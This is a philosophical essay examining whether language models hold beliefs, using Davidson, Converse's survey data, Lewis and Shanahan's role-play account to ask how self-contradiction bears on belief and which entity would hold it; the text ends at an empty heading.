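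By Goldstein and Lederman's standard, this is evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about these patients and players. However, a simple risk calculator would meet that standard too. If it estimated a patient's chance of kidney disease and recommended a test whenever the estimate exceeded a given threshold, that estimate would predict its decisions perfectly. An interpretationist can accept that the calculator has a very limited belief, or reply that a system needs a richer range of behaviour before it is useful to attribute beliefs to it. Anyone who finds both replies unsatisfying will think that belief requires more than predictable behaviour. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

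### A state with truth as its standard

On normative accounts, a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate this by comparing believing with imagining. If a man imagines that he is the head chef at a French restaurant, his imagining isn't defective merely because he isn't the chef, but if he believes it, his belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

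On a normative view, a belief is a state that ought to be true and is defective if false, so a false answer about manganese doesn't rule out belief. If Claude had a state that was supposed to be true and placed iron two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it had a mistaken belief. If its states were only supposed to help it write as people write, they were not beliefs, and wouldn't have been even if it had correctly answered "cobalt" every time. A contradiction looks the same in either case, so a normative theorist has to ask what the states are for.

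The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that if some widely held views of belief are correct, the structure of language models makes them incapable of beliefs and intentions. These views hold that belief is subject to a norm. Some treat the norm as a trivial or purely conceptual part of what the word "belief" means, while normativists think belief is subject to a norm in a stronger sense. She distinguishes both from theories that deny belief has any norms.

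One way to resist this is to deny that belief has norms of its own. True beliefs are often useful, and some people value them for their own sake, but the same is true of sharp knives, and that doesn't mean knives are subject to a special norm of sharpness. The other way is to argue, as Hofweber and colleagues do for at least some models, that a model's states can have truth as their standard.

### Whether information is enough

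These accounts help show what is missing from the simplest argument that models have beliefs, which is that they answer many questions correctly. *Talking About Large Language Models* warns that the better a model imitates human language, the more easily people see the systems built on it as more human than they are. Shanahan does not regard a model that only predicts text as a believer. People ordinarily use the word "belief" for creatures that interact with the world and can check what they think against it. A woman who thinks there is milk in the fridge can open the door and find out that she was wrong, but a model that only predicts text cannot make this kind of check.

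This objection is strongest against base models, which only predict text. A chatbot that can search the web or run a program has some way to detect its errors, even if its only evidence about the milk is more text. Whether that is enough contact with the world is a question about grounding.

A related worry is that a model only carries information, like the dictionary and the snow in Hofweber and colleagues' comparison. Goldstein and Levinstein report a definition of information from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Under the right background conditions, a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p*, given the state, is 1:

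*P*(*p* | state) = 1

Some philosophers require only that the state make *p* more probable. By either standard, tracks in the snow can carry the information that a deer has passed.

One reason to deny that the snow knows this is that it does nothing with the information. It melts at the same temperature whether a deer or a fox has crossed it. A dictionary likewise contains the same definitions whatever question the reader is trying to answer, and the reader has to look them up. A language model's inner states, however, affect what it writes, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments on models' internal activity as evidence of this. The comparison with a dictionary therefore shows that information is not enough for belief, but not that information is all a model has.

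Using information is not enough for belief. A thermostat uses the temperature to switch the heating on, but most people outside Dennett's camp would hesitate to say it believes that the room is cold. The thermostat can do only one thing with its information, whereas a person who believes that the room is cold can put on a jumper, warn a guest or conclude that the boiler has failed. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two, probably nearer the person when it comes to talking and inferring. The claim that it merely carries information becomes less plausible as it uses that information in more varied ways.

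### Whether a predictor of text answers to the truth

Hofweber and colleagues have a stronger argument about base models, which survives even if a model's states represent the world and the model uses them:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for a base model's states depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A base model is supposed only to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text.
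4. So its states are correct when they help it match the text, whether or not they are true.
5. So none of them are beliefs.

Suppose most of the training text repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. A base model that gives a high probability to "ten" before "per cent" in sentences about this is doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that has built an inner picture of the world. That picture might help the model predict text, and might even be accurate. But a simpler, false picture that helped just as much would be no worse for that purpose.

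In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann respond to arguments that language models cannot have beliefs. They reply that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, because people often write about what happened, and a system that keeps track of what happened can better predict what they will write. The published version, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), calls these arguments "misguided" and treats whether models have beliefs as an empirical question.

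Hofweber and colleagues can accept that the truth is useful for predicting text and still argue that this does not make it the standard. But the same could be said of animals. Natural selection favoured brains that helped animals survive and reproduce, and a false belief can help with that too, as when an animal flees from every stick that looks like a snake. If a state cannot be a belief when truth was only a means to some other end, it is hard to see how evolution could have produced beliefs.

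One way out is to say that a part can have its own function within a larger process. Hearts evolved because they helped animals to reproduce, but the function of a heart is to pump blood, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Similarly, the function of a brain state may be to represent the surroundings accurately, because that is how it helped animals to reproduce. This seems right, but a defender of base models can make the same argument. If some of a model's states improve its predictions *by* representing the world accurately, then that may be their function, and they would be defective when they failed to do it. Whether a given model has such states depends on what training produced inside it, which we can't learn from a description of the training task alone. The doubtful step in the argument is therefore step 2, which infers the standard for each of the model's states from the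 task of the whole model.

Hofweber and colleagues restrict their own conclusion in a different way. They think that models may well have beliefs if truth enters into what they are supposed to do, and they describe three ways in which that could happen:

- Developers can reward a base model for truthful answers, so that its states come to serve truthfulness as well as prediction.
- They can connect it to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it.
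- They can choose training text because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough, because then truth has no part in what the model is for.

Each of these leaves a gap between what the model is given and what is true. People who rate answers reward what they believe to be true, so if they share the myth about the brain, they will reward the model for repeating it. A camera shows only how things look. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and add that human perception has the same long-standing problem. If the gap between appearance and reality does not prevent people from having beliefs, it is a poor reason to deny that a model has them.

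The argument about base models therefore settles little about the chatbots people actually use. Their training rewards both truthfulness and agreeableness, and knowing what was rewarded is not enough to show which of a chatbot's states track the truth and which only help it please users.

### Whether talking like a believer is evidence of belief

Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* that philosophers should start from the observable fact that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question requires knowing things, and knowing something requires believing it, so they conclude that the model has beliefs. They see no need to choose a theory of belief first, or to look at how the model computes its next word.

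The weakest part of this argument is its starting observation, that chatbots answer questions. A railway timetable "answers" the question of when the next train leaves only in the sense that a passenger can find the answer in it. Cappelen and Dever insist that chatbots literally answer questions, and talking to a chatbot that takes up a follow-up question is certainly more like talking to a clerk than like reading a timetable. But anyone who doubts that the model knows things will also doubt that it answers in the sense that implies knowledge. The argument is more useful for showing how many ordinary descriptions of chatbots a sceptic has to give up than for persuading the sceptic.

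*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a more cautious appeal to ordinary practice. People readily talk about what a model knows, believes or wants, and this gives us a reason to accept such descriptions, though further evidence can defeat that reason. It gives us much less reason to accept that a model is conscious, because that is a more demanding claim about what the model is like. This seems a sensible place to start, though people may talk about chatbots differently as they get used to them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) notes a striking increase in the number of people who attribute minds to AI systems, but the increase alone can't show that they have learned something rather than been taken in.

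The main objection to relying on how chatbots talk is that developers train them on human writing. People write "I think", defend their opinions and admit mistakes, and a system that imitates their writing well will do these things whether or not it believes anything. How much this weakens the evidence depends on a ratio:

odds of belief after hearing the talk = odds before × *P*(talk | belief) / *P*(talk | no belief)

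Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with beliefs would have a 95 per cent chance of talking like a believer, and that a model without beliefs, trained on the same text, would have a 90 per cent chance. The first chance is only about 1.06 times the second, so hearing the model talk should hardly change anyone's mind about whether it has beliefs. If a visitor from another planet who had never met a human used "I think" correctly, the evidence would be strong, because a visitor without beliefs would be very unlikely to do that.

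The objection doesn't show that models lack beliefs, and it applies to some kinds of talk more than others. A system could easily pick up the phrase "I believe" from its training text, and it could memorise that Paris is the capital of France. It is much harder to see how copying alone could teach it to estimate a new patient's risk and then give matching answers to sixteen differently worded questions. Smolin and Wilder's results are therefore better evidence of belief than a chatbot's remarks about its own opinions, although the risk calculator shows that a very simple system can also be competent.

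Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea that models have beliefs, require more than fluent text. They think belief takes both inner representations and stable tendencies to act. They find such representations in models. For example, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves had inner states that matched the board. They are less sure about the tendencies to act, which in their view depend on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive of plans but not decisive. Contradictions bear directly on this question, because it is hard to explain a model's behaviour by its goals if it keeps changing course.

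### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel also proposes a term for people who want to describe models without deciding whether they really believe. On his own account, full belief includes conscious experiences such as surprise and doubt, so a system without any would be at best an in-between believer. He therefore defines *belief\**, written with an asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if:

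- it consistently says so, in whatever words, when someone asks;
- it often says so when the point bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it usually draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing;
- these tendencies stay fairly stable unless it meets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves "consistently", "often" and "rarely" vague, as they would be in a description of an extravert, and recommends attributing belief\* when the attribution is good enough for the purpose. Someone planning a holiday can rely on a model's belief\* about Paris, but someone checking a chemistry paper should not rely on one about cobalt. When a nursing robot rolls to the drawer where it left the pills, after somebody has moved them, the word "believes" is almost unavoidable. Schwitzgebel expects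 that people will soon drop the asterisk and that the meaning of "believe" will change.

David Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* to describe a model whose behaviour an observer can interpret as that of a believer, whether or not the model has real beliefs or any experience. Interpretationists use the same test but also claim that passing it is all there is to believing. Chalmers's definition doesn't include that claim, so researchers can discuss what a model quasi-believes without first settling debates in the philosophy of mind.

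Contradictions still matter under either term. Claude's answers about manganese failed Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* because they conflicted. A weaker version of Argument A therefore requires no claim about consciousness or about what real belief is. Its conclusion is that where a model's answers are unstable enough, the model doesn't even have a belief\*. Schwitzgebel expects no sharp boundary between a model's beliefs\* and its wobbly responses, so applying this version requires testing the model subject by subject.

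## How much contradiction a believer can survive

Argument A relies on the premise that a believer would not contradict itself, or at least not in the way a language model does. The most influential support for this premise comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote about how one person works out what another means and believes.

Suppose a neighbour says there is a fox in the garden. We take her to believe this partly because we assume she believes much else, such as that foxes are animals and that the garden is outdoors. If she then said that foxes are a kind of envelope and that her garden is a number, we would no longer know what she meant by "fox", so we would not credit her with even an odd belief about one. Davidson held that a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern of other beliefs. On this view, if an interpreter could find no pattern that was largely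 consistent, and largely true by the interpreter's own standards, there would be no reason to think the speaker believed anything.

This makes coherence a condition for having beliefs at all, but a loose one. Davidson, who wrote several papers on irrationality, accepted that someone can believe a proposition and its negation, as long as she does not put the two together. The rest of what she believes still shows what the two beliefs are about. Similarly, the HTTPS answers agreed about what a website, a padlock and encryption are, and without that agreement no reader could have said what the conflict was about. On Davidson's view, contradictions would threaten all of a model's beliefs only if they spread until readers could no longer tell what its words referred to, which rarely happens with current chatbots.

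### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) use a related idea in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*. They claim that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that it does not think.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) rejects the argument but sets out its terms. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. According to Stoljar and Zhang, any beliefs ChatGPT starts from are about which tokens tend to follow which. The belief that "Paris" usually comes after "The capital of France is" does not by itself support any conclusion about where the French government sits.

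That charge concerns evidence, and it would apply equally to a model that never contradicted itself. Contradictions could still support it in a limited way. If *E* is the model's evidence and *p* is some proposition, then

*P*(*p* | *E*) + *P*(not-*p* | *E*) = 1,

so the same evidence cannot make both *p* and not-*p* more likely than not. A model that infers each of them from *E* has made at least one bad inference, but perhaps only one. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice and contradicts itself on 20 of them. This proves that at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, which leaves up to 90 per cent that could be right. If the two conversations contained different text, the model's evidence may have differed too, and then even a contradiction need not involve a bad inference.

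The claim that a model has evidence only about tokens is also questionable. A woman who reads in the newspaper that a bridge is closed starts from marks on paper, but she learns about the bridge because she understands the marks. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a model doesn't understand them. Their argument would then depend on Argument B's premise that models understand nothing.

Gottlieb and colleagues attack the other premise, that thinkers are rational. Stoljar and Zhang mean it only as a rule that holds by and large, and they allow for the systematic errors that psychologists find in people. They defend it by imagining a creature that never once responds correctly to its evidence. It would be better, they think, to say that this creature doesn't think than to say that it thinks extremely badly. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a bad inference is still an inference, as a maths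 teacher assumes when she marks one wrong:

1. Anything that is irrational over some period is making incorrect inferences.
2. Anything that makes incorrect inferences is making inferences.
3. Making inferences is thinking.
4. So anything that is irrational over some period is thinking.

Stoljar and Zhang could accept all of this and add that nothing is completely irrational. Refuting them requires a possible mind that reasons, but nearly always badly. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's theory of inference, which Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, seems to allow such a mind. On this theory, a mind infers when a built-in rule takes it from one thought to another because of how the thoughts are structured, even if the rule is a bad one. A mind might infer "It rained" from "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet", and have no better rule.

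A follower of Davidson would ask what makes this mind's "if" mean *if*, when it never uses the word as that meaning requires. The dispute is therefore about whether a thought's content depends on how the thinker reasons with it. People who think it doesn't can accept a thinker with any amount of incoherence, while people who think it does must set a limit. The behaviour of real people suggests that this limit should be high.

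### Inconsistent people

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. Suppose that she makes 100 claims, that they are independent of one another, and that her credence in each is 0.99. The chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.63. She has good reason to believe each claim and good reason to believe what she says in the preface, yet these 101 beliefs cannot all be true. Anyone who thinks that 0.63 is too low for belief can lengthen the book. With 300 such claims, the chance of a mistake rises to about 0.95.

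In the preface paradox, the author's credences are coherent, and the inconsistency appears only when we turn them into beliefs that she either has or lacks. No two of her beliefs directly contradict each other, and coherent credences can never put both a proposition and its negation above one half. Similarly, a model could reasonably stand by each of a hundred answers while admitting that some are probably wrong, but the paradox doesn't excuse two answers that directly contradict each other, as those about HTTPS did.

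A direct conflict can be blameless too, as Saul Kripke showed in 1979 with the story of Pierre. Pierre grows up in France and concludes from what he hears that "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a shabby part of London, picks up English from his neighbours, and concludes that "London is not pretty". He seems to believe both that London is pretty and that it is not. Because he never realises that the two names refer to the same city, he could be a brilliant logician and still not find the conflict. Kripke presented the case as a puzzle and did not claim to know what Pierre believes. A model that praised London in French and disparaged it in English would resemble Pierre, but ignorance of the names would not usually explain the conflict, since the model can translate "Londres".

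In 1982, David Lewis described a contradiction in his own past beliefs. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis plainly did not believe everything. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that he relied on different fragments in different situations. In one fragment the street ran east to west, in another the railway ran north to south, and in both they were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

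Fragments might explain why a model answers one way after a flat-earth rant and another way after a page of a school textbook. This explanation works only if the situation predicts which answer the model gives, and the model also accepts what follows from that answer. Lewis, for example, would presumably have expected to see the sun set near the end of Nassau Street while he was thinking of it as running east to west. When a model answers "yes" and then "no" to the same prompt because of a random draw, the situation has not changed, so nothing would call up a different fragment.

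Christopher Cherniak asked in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) how much consistency belief requires. No finite creature can be perfectly consistent. A truth table for 100 independent beliefs has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish. But if belief required no consistency at all, knowing what people believe would not help us predict what they will do. Cherniak therefore required only that a believer sometimes remove inconsistencies that arise and make some of the inferences that suit her aims.

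In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse describes an experiment in which students met this standard without being asked to. The psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire without telling the students that the parts were connected. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were significantly less inconsistent. Apparently, considering the related statements at around the same time was enough for them to start adjusting their beliefs. A model with fixed weights cannot improve between separate conversations in this way, though it might within one.

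### When unstable answers mean no opinion

Converse's research is the best human precedent for Argument A, because he inferred from people's unstable answers that many of them had no opinion. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same questions about policy, such as whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews. Ten would have done so if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have taken the same side both times, although he had no repeated interviews with them.

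People might simply have changed their minds over the years. In that case their answers in 1958 should have predicted those in 1960 better than their answers in 1956 did, and generally they did not. Converse proposed instead that the public consisted of people with a firm opinion and people who answered at random. If *s* is the share with a firm opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

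*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2,

because half of the random answers match by luck. Setting this equal to thirteen in twenty gives *s* = 0.3. On these figures, 35 per cent of the public would repeat an answer by luck and 30 per cent from conviction, so most of the people who looked consistent would be guessing.

Under this model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing, so among these people the correlation between the second and third answers should be zero. Those who did not change sides are a mixture of guessers and people with real opinions, and for the question about power and housing Converse calculated that their correlation should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. He concluded that fewer than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. The other questions fitted the model less well, which he put down to a small number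 of people who really had changed their minds.

Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the early objections, including Christopher Achen's, that the error came mainly from the survey questions, and Robert Erikson's, that the data rule out a strict division into firm believers and guessers. Smith thinks that attitudes shade gradually into non-attitudes. He also reports that when interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, typically another 20 to 25 per cent of people choose it. Some of the conflict in a model's answers may likewise come from instructions to say yes or no.

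Later critics reduced the effect of any one badly worded question by combining answers to several. Using this method, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found in *The Strength of Issues* that opinions on broad subjects were much more stable than Converse had thought. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which draws on surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, calls the apparent instability "overstated and outdated".

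Averaging cannot show whether the questions or people's opinions cause the randomness in their answers, because it smooths out both kinds. In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) tried to separate the two. They studied 475 Americans who answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976, and averaged each person's answers for each year. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 among people who could say which presidential candidate was further to the left on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who could do so on none. If poor questions were the main problem, both groups should have been about equally unstable. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

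Converse's inference from unstable answers to the absence of an opinion is still defensible, but it applies only to the topic in question. The people who guessed about electric power had stable party loyalties, and they no doubt believed they lived in America. Their case supports a version of Argument A that denies a model's beliefs topic by topic rather than all at once.

Unstable answers might also reflect too many considerations rather than none. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones they happen to draw on. Much the same happens when a model samples one of several lines of reasoning. Converse considered a similar possibility, that the unstable respondents were torn, but found it absurd for the question about power and housing because they would all have had to be torn exactly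 fifty-fifty.

An interviewer cannot see how far a person leans towards an answer, but researchers can estimate the probability that a model gives to each answer. If a model gives 0.7 to "yes", it is leaning and doesn't fit either of Converse's groups. A probability of 0.5 could come from ignorance of the issue or from a good grasp of evenly balanced evidence. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether relevant evidence shifts the probability in the right direction.

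### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Lewis, Makinson's author and Converse's respondents are all subject to coherence norms even when they break them, so they are at worst irrational, not arational like a toaster. According to Hofweber and colleagues, whether a language model is arational depends on how its developers trained it.

One argument is that people ought to be coherent because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Two witnesses may disagree about whether a traffic light was red, but the light was not both red and not red. A base model learns to match text, which is full of contradictions. If it gave the same view of the Earth's shape after a flat-earth rant as after a page of a textbook, it would be worse at matching text. On this argument, a base model doesn't have to be coherent, so its contradictions are not failures.

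If a model is trained for truthfulness and has beliefs that help produce its text, then part of the function of those beliefs is to be true. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so at least one must fail at that function. Such a model ought to be coherent, and if its beliefs conflict, it is irrational in the same sense as a person with conflicting beliefs.

For Argument A, this means that the same pair of contradictory sentences can be a success for a base model and a fault in an assistant. The contradiction does not show a lack of beliefs in either case. The base model would have contradicted itself even if it had worked as intended, and an assistant can hold irrational beliefs only if it has beliefs.

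The argument from truth to coherence is weaker for large sets of beliefs. When Makinson's author adds the belief that her book contains a mistake, she makes her beliefs inconsistent. But if she gave up that belief to restore consistency, she would probably be giving up a truth. Aiming at truth is therefore a strong reason not to believe both that the gate is shut and that it isn't, but a much weaker reason to make hundreds of beliefs fully consistent.

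### Whether a mind that only associates could believe

Gottlieb and colleagues think that models may be arational in a different way from toasters. They argue that models, if they think at all, probably think by association, as when the thought of salt brings pepper to mind. This step isn't an inference, so it is neither rational nor irrational.

Associations also resist argument. Gottlieb and colleagues borrow an example about lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. Someone who vomits after eating it may feel sick at the smell for years, even after learning that the real cause was poison on the fish. Repeatedly smelling lutefisk without getting sick can weaken the link (extinction), as can pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). If only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change a step between two thoughts, the step is probably associative.

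They then apply this test to the ways in which people change a model's behaviour:

- Further training on text works like extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose the habit after reading many sentences in which the two words do not occur together.
- Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage answers such as "that's a stupid question".
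- Changing the temperature tells us nothing, since it does not act on any particular step.
- Conversation is the difficult case, because a user can give a model a reason and the model may change its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the reason moves the model. A reason moves someone only if she believes it, and they place a model's beliefs, if it has any, in its weights, which conversation leaves unchanged.

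It is doubtful that a model must change lastingly before it can believe what it is told in conversation. A woman who hears that a meeting has moved to three o'clock can act on it at once, and it would be odd to wait for lasting changes in her brain before saying that she believes it. If a model can believe what it has only in its context window, users may be able to change its beliefs by giving it reasons. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, changing the stakes in the instructions changed the strongest models' decisions about patients largely as it should have, which fixed links between ideas seem to explain poorly.

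Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, their claim leaves open whether models have beliefs, because it is about the steps between thoughts and not the thoughts themselves. In principle, association could connect complete propositions, so that thinking *Paris is in France* led to thinking *Lyon is in France*. But association alone does not build propositions. A man who always thinks "unscrupulous" when he hears "lawyer" may not believe that lawyers are unscrupulous, and may sincerely deny it. An associative mind would need some other way of forming complete propositions before it could believe anything.

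A purely associative mind would also need to use its thoughts as beliefs. Representationalists expect beliefs to combine into new conclusions, which the thoughts in such a mind never do. A dispositionalist might still call it an in-between believer if its associations produced enough of the right behaviour. In either case, contradictions would be unsurprising, because no process would check one thought against another. They would be a symptom of how the mind worked, and its failure to draw conclusions would be a better reason to deny it beliefs.

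### Which conflicts count against belief

A local conflict, like Claude's over cobalt, threatens only a few beliefs. To threaten everything a model might believe, the conflict would have to include the common knowledge that readers rely on to tell what the model is talking about.

It also matters whether the believer had both halves of the conflict in view. Lewis had never considered his three beliefs together, and Pierre could not have seen his conflict by thinking harder. But if a man looks at a gate, says it is both shut and not shut, and sees nothing to explain, we can hardly say what he believes about it. Contradictions within one reply, like the one in Claude's reply about cobalt, are therefore more serious than contradictions between conversations, where the model never had both answers in its context window.

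The most informative test is how a model responds after someone points out a contradiction. Withdrawing an answer is not enough, because the models that accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain withdrew a correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model withdraws its answer in 90 cases out of 100 when a user points out a real contradiction, and in 85 out of 100 when the user has made one up. Whether it withdraws then depends very little on whether there is anything to correct. If it withdrew in only 10 of the 100 made-up cases, that would be good evidence that it responds to the contradiction itself.

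A real correction should also change the beliefs that depended on the mistake. After Lewis changed his mind about Nassau Street, he should have expected the sunset in a different place. A model that withdraws its claim that HTTPS provides only encryption should change its explanation of what a padlock shows when the address bar contains the bank's correct address. If it repeats the old explanation two sentences later, it has changed only its wording.

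## Which thing would hold the belief: the model, the conversation or the character

When a user points out a mistake and a chatbot corrects it, we naturally assume that whoever gives the second answer also gave the first. That is a safe assumption about a person but not about a language model, and Argument A depends on it. If one sister says that the family cottage has a slate roof and the other says that it is thatched, at least one of them is wrong, but neither has contradicted herself. Whether a model contradicts itself likewise depends on what "itself" refers to. There are four main candidates:

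- The *weights* are the same for every user, and they change only when the developers train the model again.
- An *instance* is the model together with the text in its context window, so each conversation has its own.
- A *character* is the speaker the model portrays, such as a helpful assistant. The same character can appear in many conversations, and a model can drop it partway through one.
- The *deployed system* is the whole product, including any notes it saves about the user, its search tool, and sometimes several models that take turns.

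Claude gave its two HTTPS answers in separate conversations, but it could have given both in one.

| If the believer is | Answers in two conversations | Answers in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| the weights | contradiction | contradiction |
| the instance | two believers disagree | contradiction or change of mind |
| the character | contradiction, if the same character gave both | contradiction or change of mind, unless the character changed |
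| the deployed system | contradiction, at least if it remembers the first answer | contradiction or change of mind |

The weights don't change during a conversation, so any belief they contained during the first answer was still there during the second. But the weights probably don't contain a belief about HTTPS at all. They determine how likely each answer is after a given text, and it isn't inconsistent for both answers to have some probability.

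If the deployed system saves its first answer and loads it into the second conversation, its earlier claim is part of its input when it denies that claim. Otherwise the system is like a bank whose branches quote different fees. Customers may say that the bank contradicts itself, although no clerk does. Memory and tools may also make the system a better candidate for having beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan is less cautious about using the word "belief" for systems that add more capabilities to the bare model. He also suggests, in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), that lasting memory and a longer lifetime could narrow the gap between playing a role and being authentic.

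### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the best-known argument that a model plays roles without holding beliefs of its own. In its thought experiment, based on a parlour game, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. The user asks yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits.

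Say that the object is a wooden musical instrument with strings, and that the model gives "violin" a probability of 0.5, "guitar" 0.3 and "cello" 0.2. The chance that two regenerated replies name different objects is

1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62.

Both replies start from the same text. If the model had settled on a violin at the start, it should say "violin" each time. Shanahan and his co-authors describe the replies differing but don't report a series of trials. The guessing-game study mentioned earlier found targets changing in much the same way. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a web app that uses a shorter version of the game to show students how one history can lead to different objects. It compares this to a "surprise" version described by physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the players don't agree on a word beforehand and each answer only has to be compatible with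 the earlier ones.

So when the model says that it has an object in mind, there may be no object that it believes is the answer. Models can still commit themselves in other cases. If a user asks for the capital of France and regenerates the reply, the answer will almost always be Paris. Models can also settle on a word before writing it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, and the line ended in "rabbit". A rhyme has to be planned, but a player of twenty questions can give consistent answers without choosing an object.

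Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its chosen object in a monologue hidden from the user. If a reasoning model writes "violin" before the first question, and the software keeps that note in the context window, regenerating the last reply should produce "violin" again. Regenerating the note might produce "cello", but a person could also have picked a different object at the start. To check that the note guides the answers, a researcher could change it to "guitar" and ask whether the object normally has four strings. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model is using the note as a record of its choice. That commitment belongs to the instance, since another conversation would have its own note or none.

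Shanahan and colleagues apply the point about the object to the speaker too. On their view, a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one, and the range narrows as the conversation continues. The characters can appear to have beliefs, but the model that simulates them has none. Their example is a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It says that France are the champions, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018. The character seems to have an honest but outdated belief, while the model is only role-playing.

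On this view, the model plays a different character in each HTTPS answer, perhaps two experts who differ slightly about what the protocol guarantees. That explains the conflict without attributing inconsistent beliefs to anyone. However, the paper concentrates on base models, and developers now train chatbots to keep playing one particular assistant. If that assistant has the same knowledge and habits across millions of conversations, it is less clearly just one passing role among many.

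### Threads and instances

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he wants a candidate that processes what the user writes, lasts through the conversation, appears to have coherent beliefs and desires, really has those beliefs and desires, and forms a single system. The beliefs here are the quasi-beliefs described earlier.

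The model does badly by these standards. As a set of weights and an architecture, it is an abstract function that never changes during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware does no better, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. Chalmers compares the entity he has in mind to an online shopping cart. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains that machines around the world jointly maintain the cart, but the customer still has one real cart with particular things in it.

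An instance would meet most of the conditions, but some services switch models during a conversation, so Chalmers prefers a *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Suppose a fast model's answer is that HTTPS guarantees a site's identity, and the service then passes the conversation to a slower model, whose answer is that it doesn't. On Chalmers's view, one quasi-believer has changed its mind or contradicted itself, whereas if each instance is a separate believer, the second instance has disagreed with the first.

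Beckmann and Butlin think the second description is better. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it can draw on when it predicts later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. The number of links alone is little evidence about minds, but the rabbit example shows that they can carry something like a plan. A different model cannot use the stored numbers, so it has to reread the transcript and build its own, and it might complete the rhyme with "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". If the conversation only moves to another server running the same model, rereading the transcript recreates nearly the same inner states, so on their view the instance can survive the move.

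This is also their reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion because only the transcript and similar weights connect one step to the next. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) also reject Birch's view and defend the idea that a character could have a continuous mind even when several models help to produce it.

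### Characters that return

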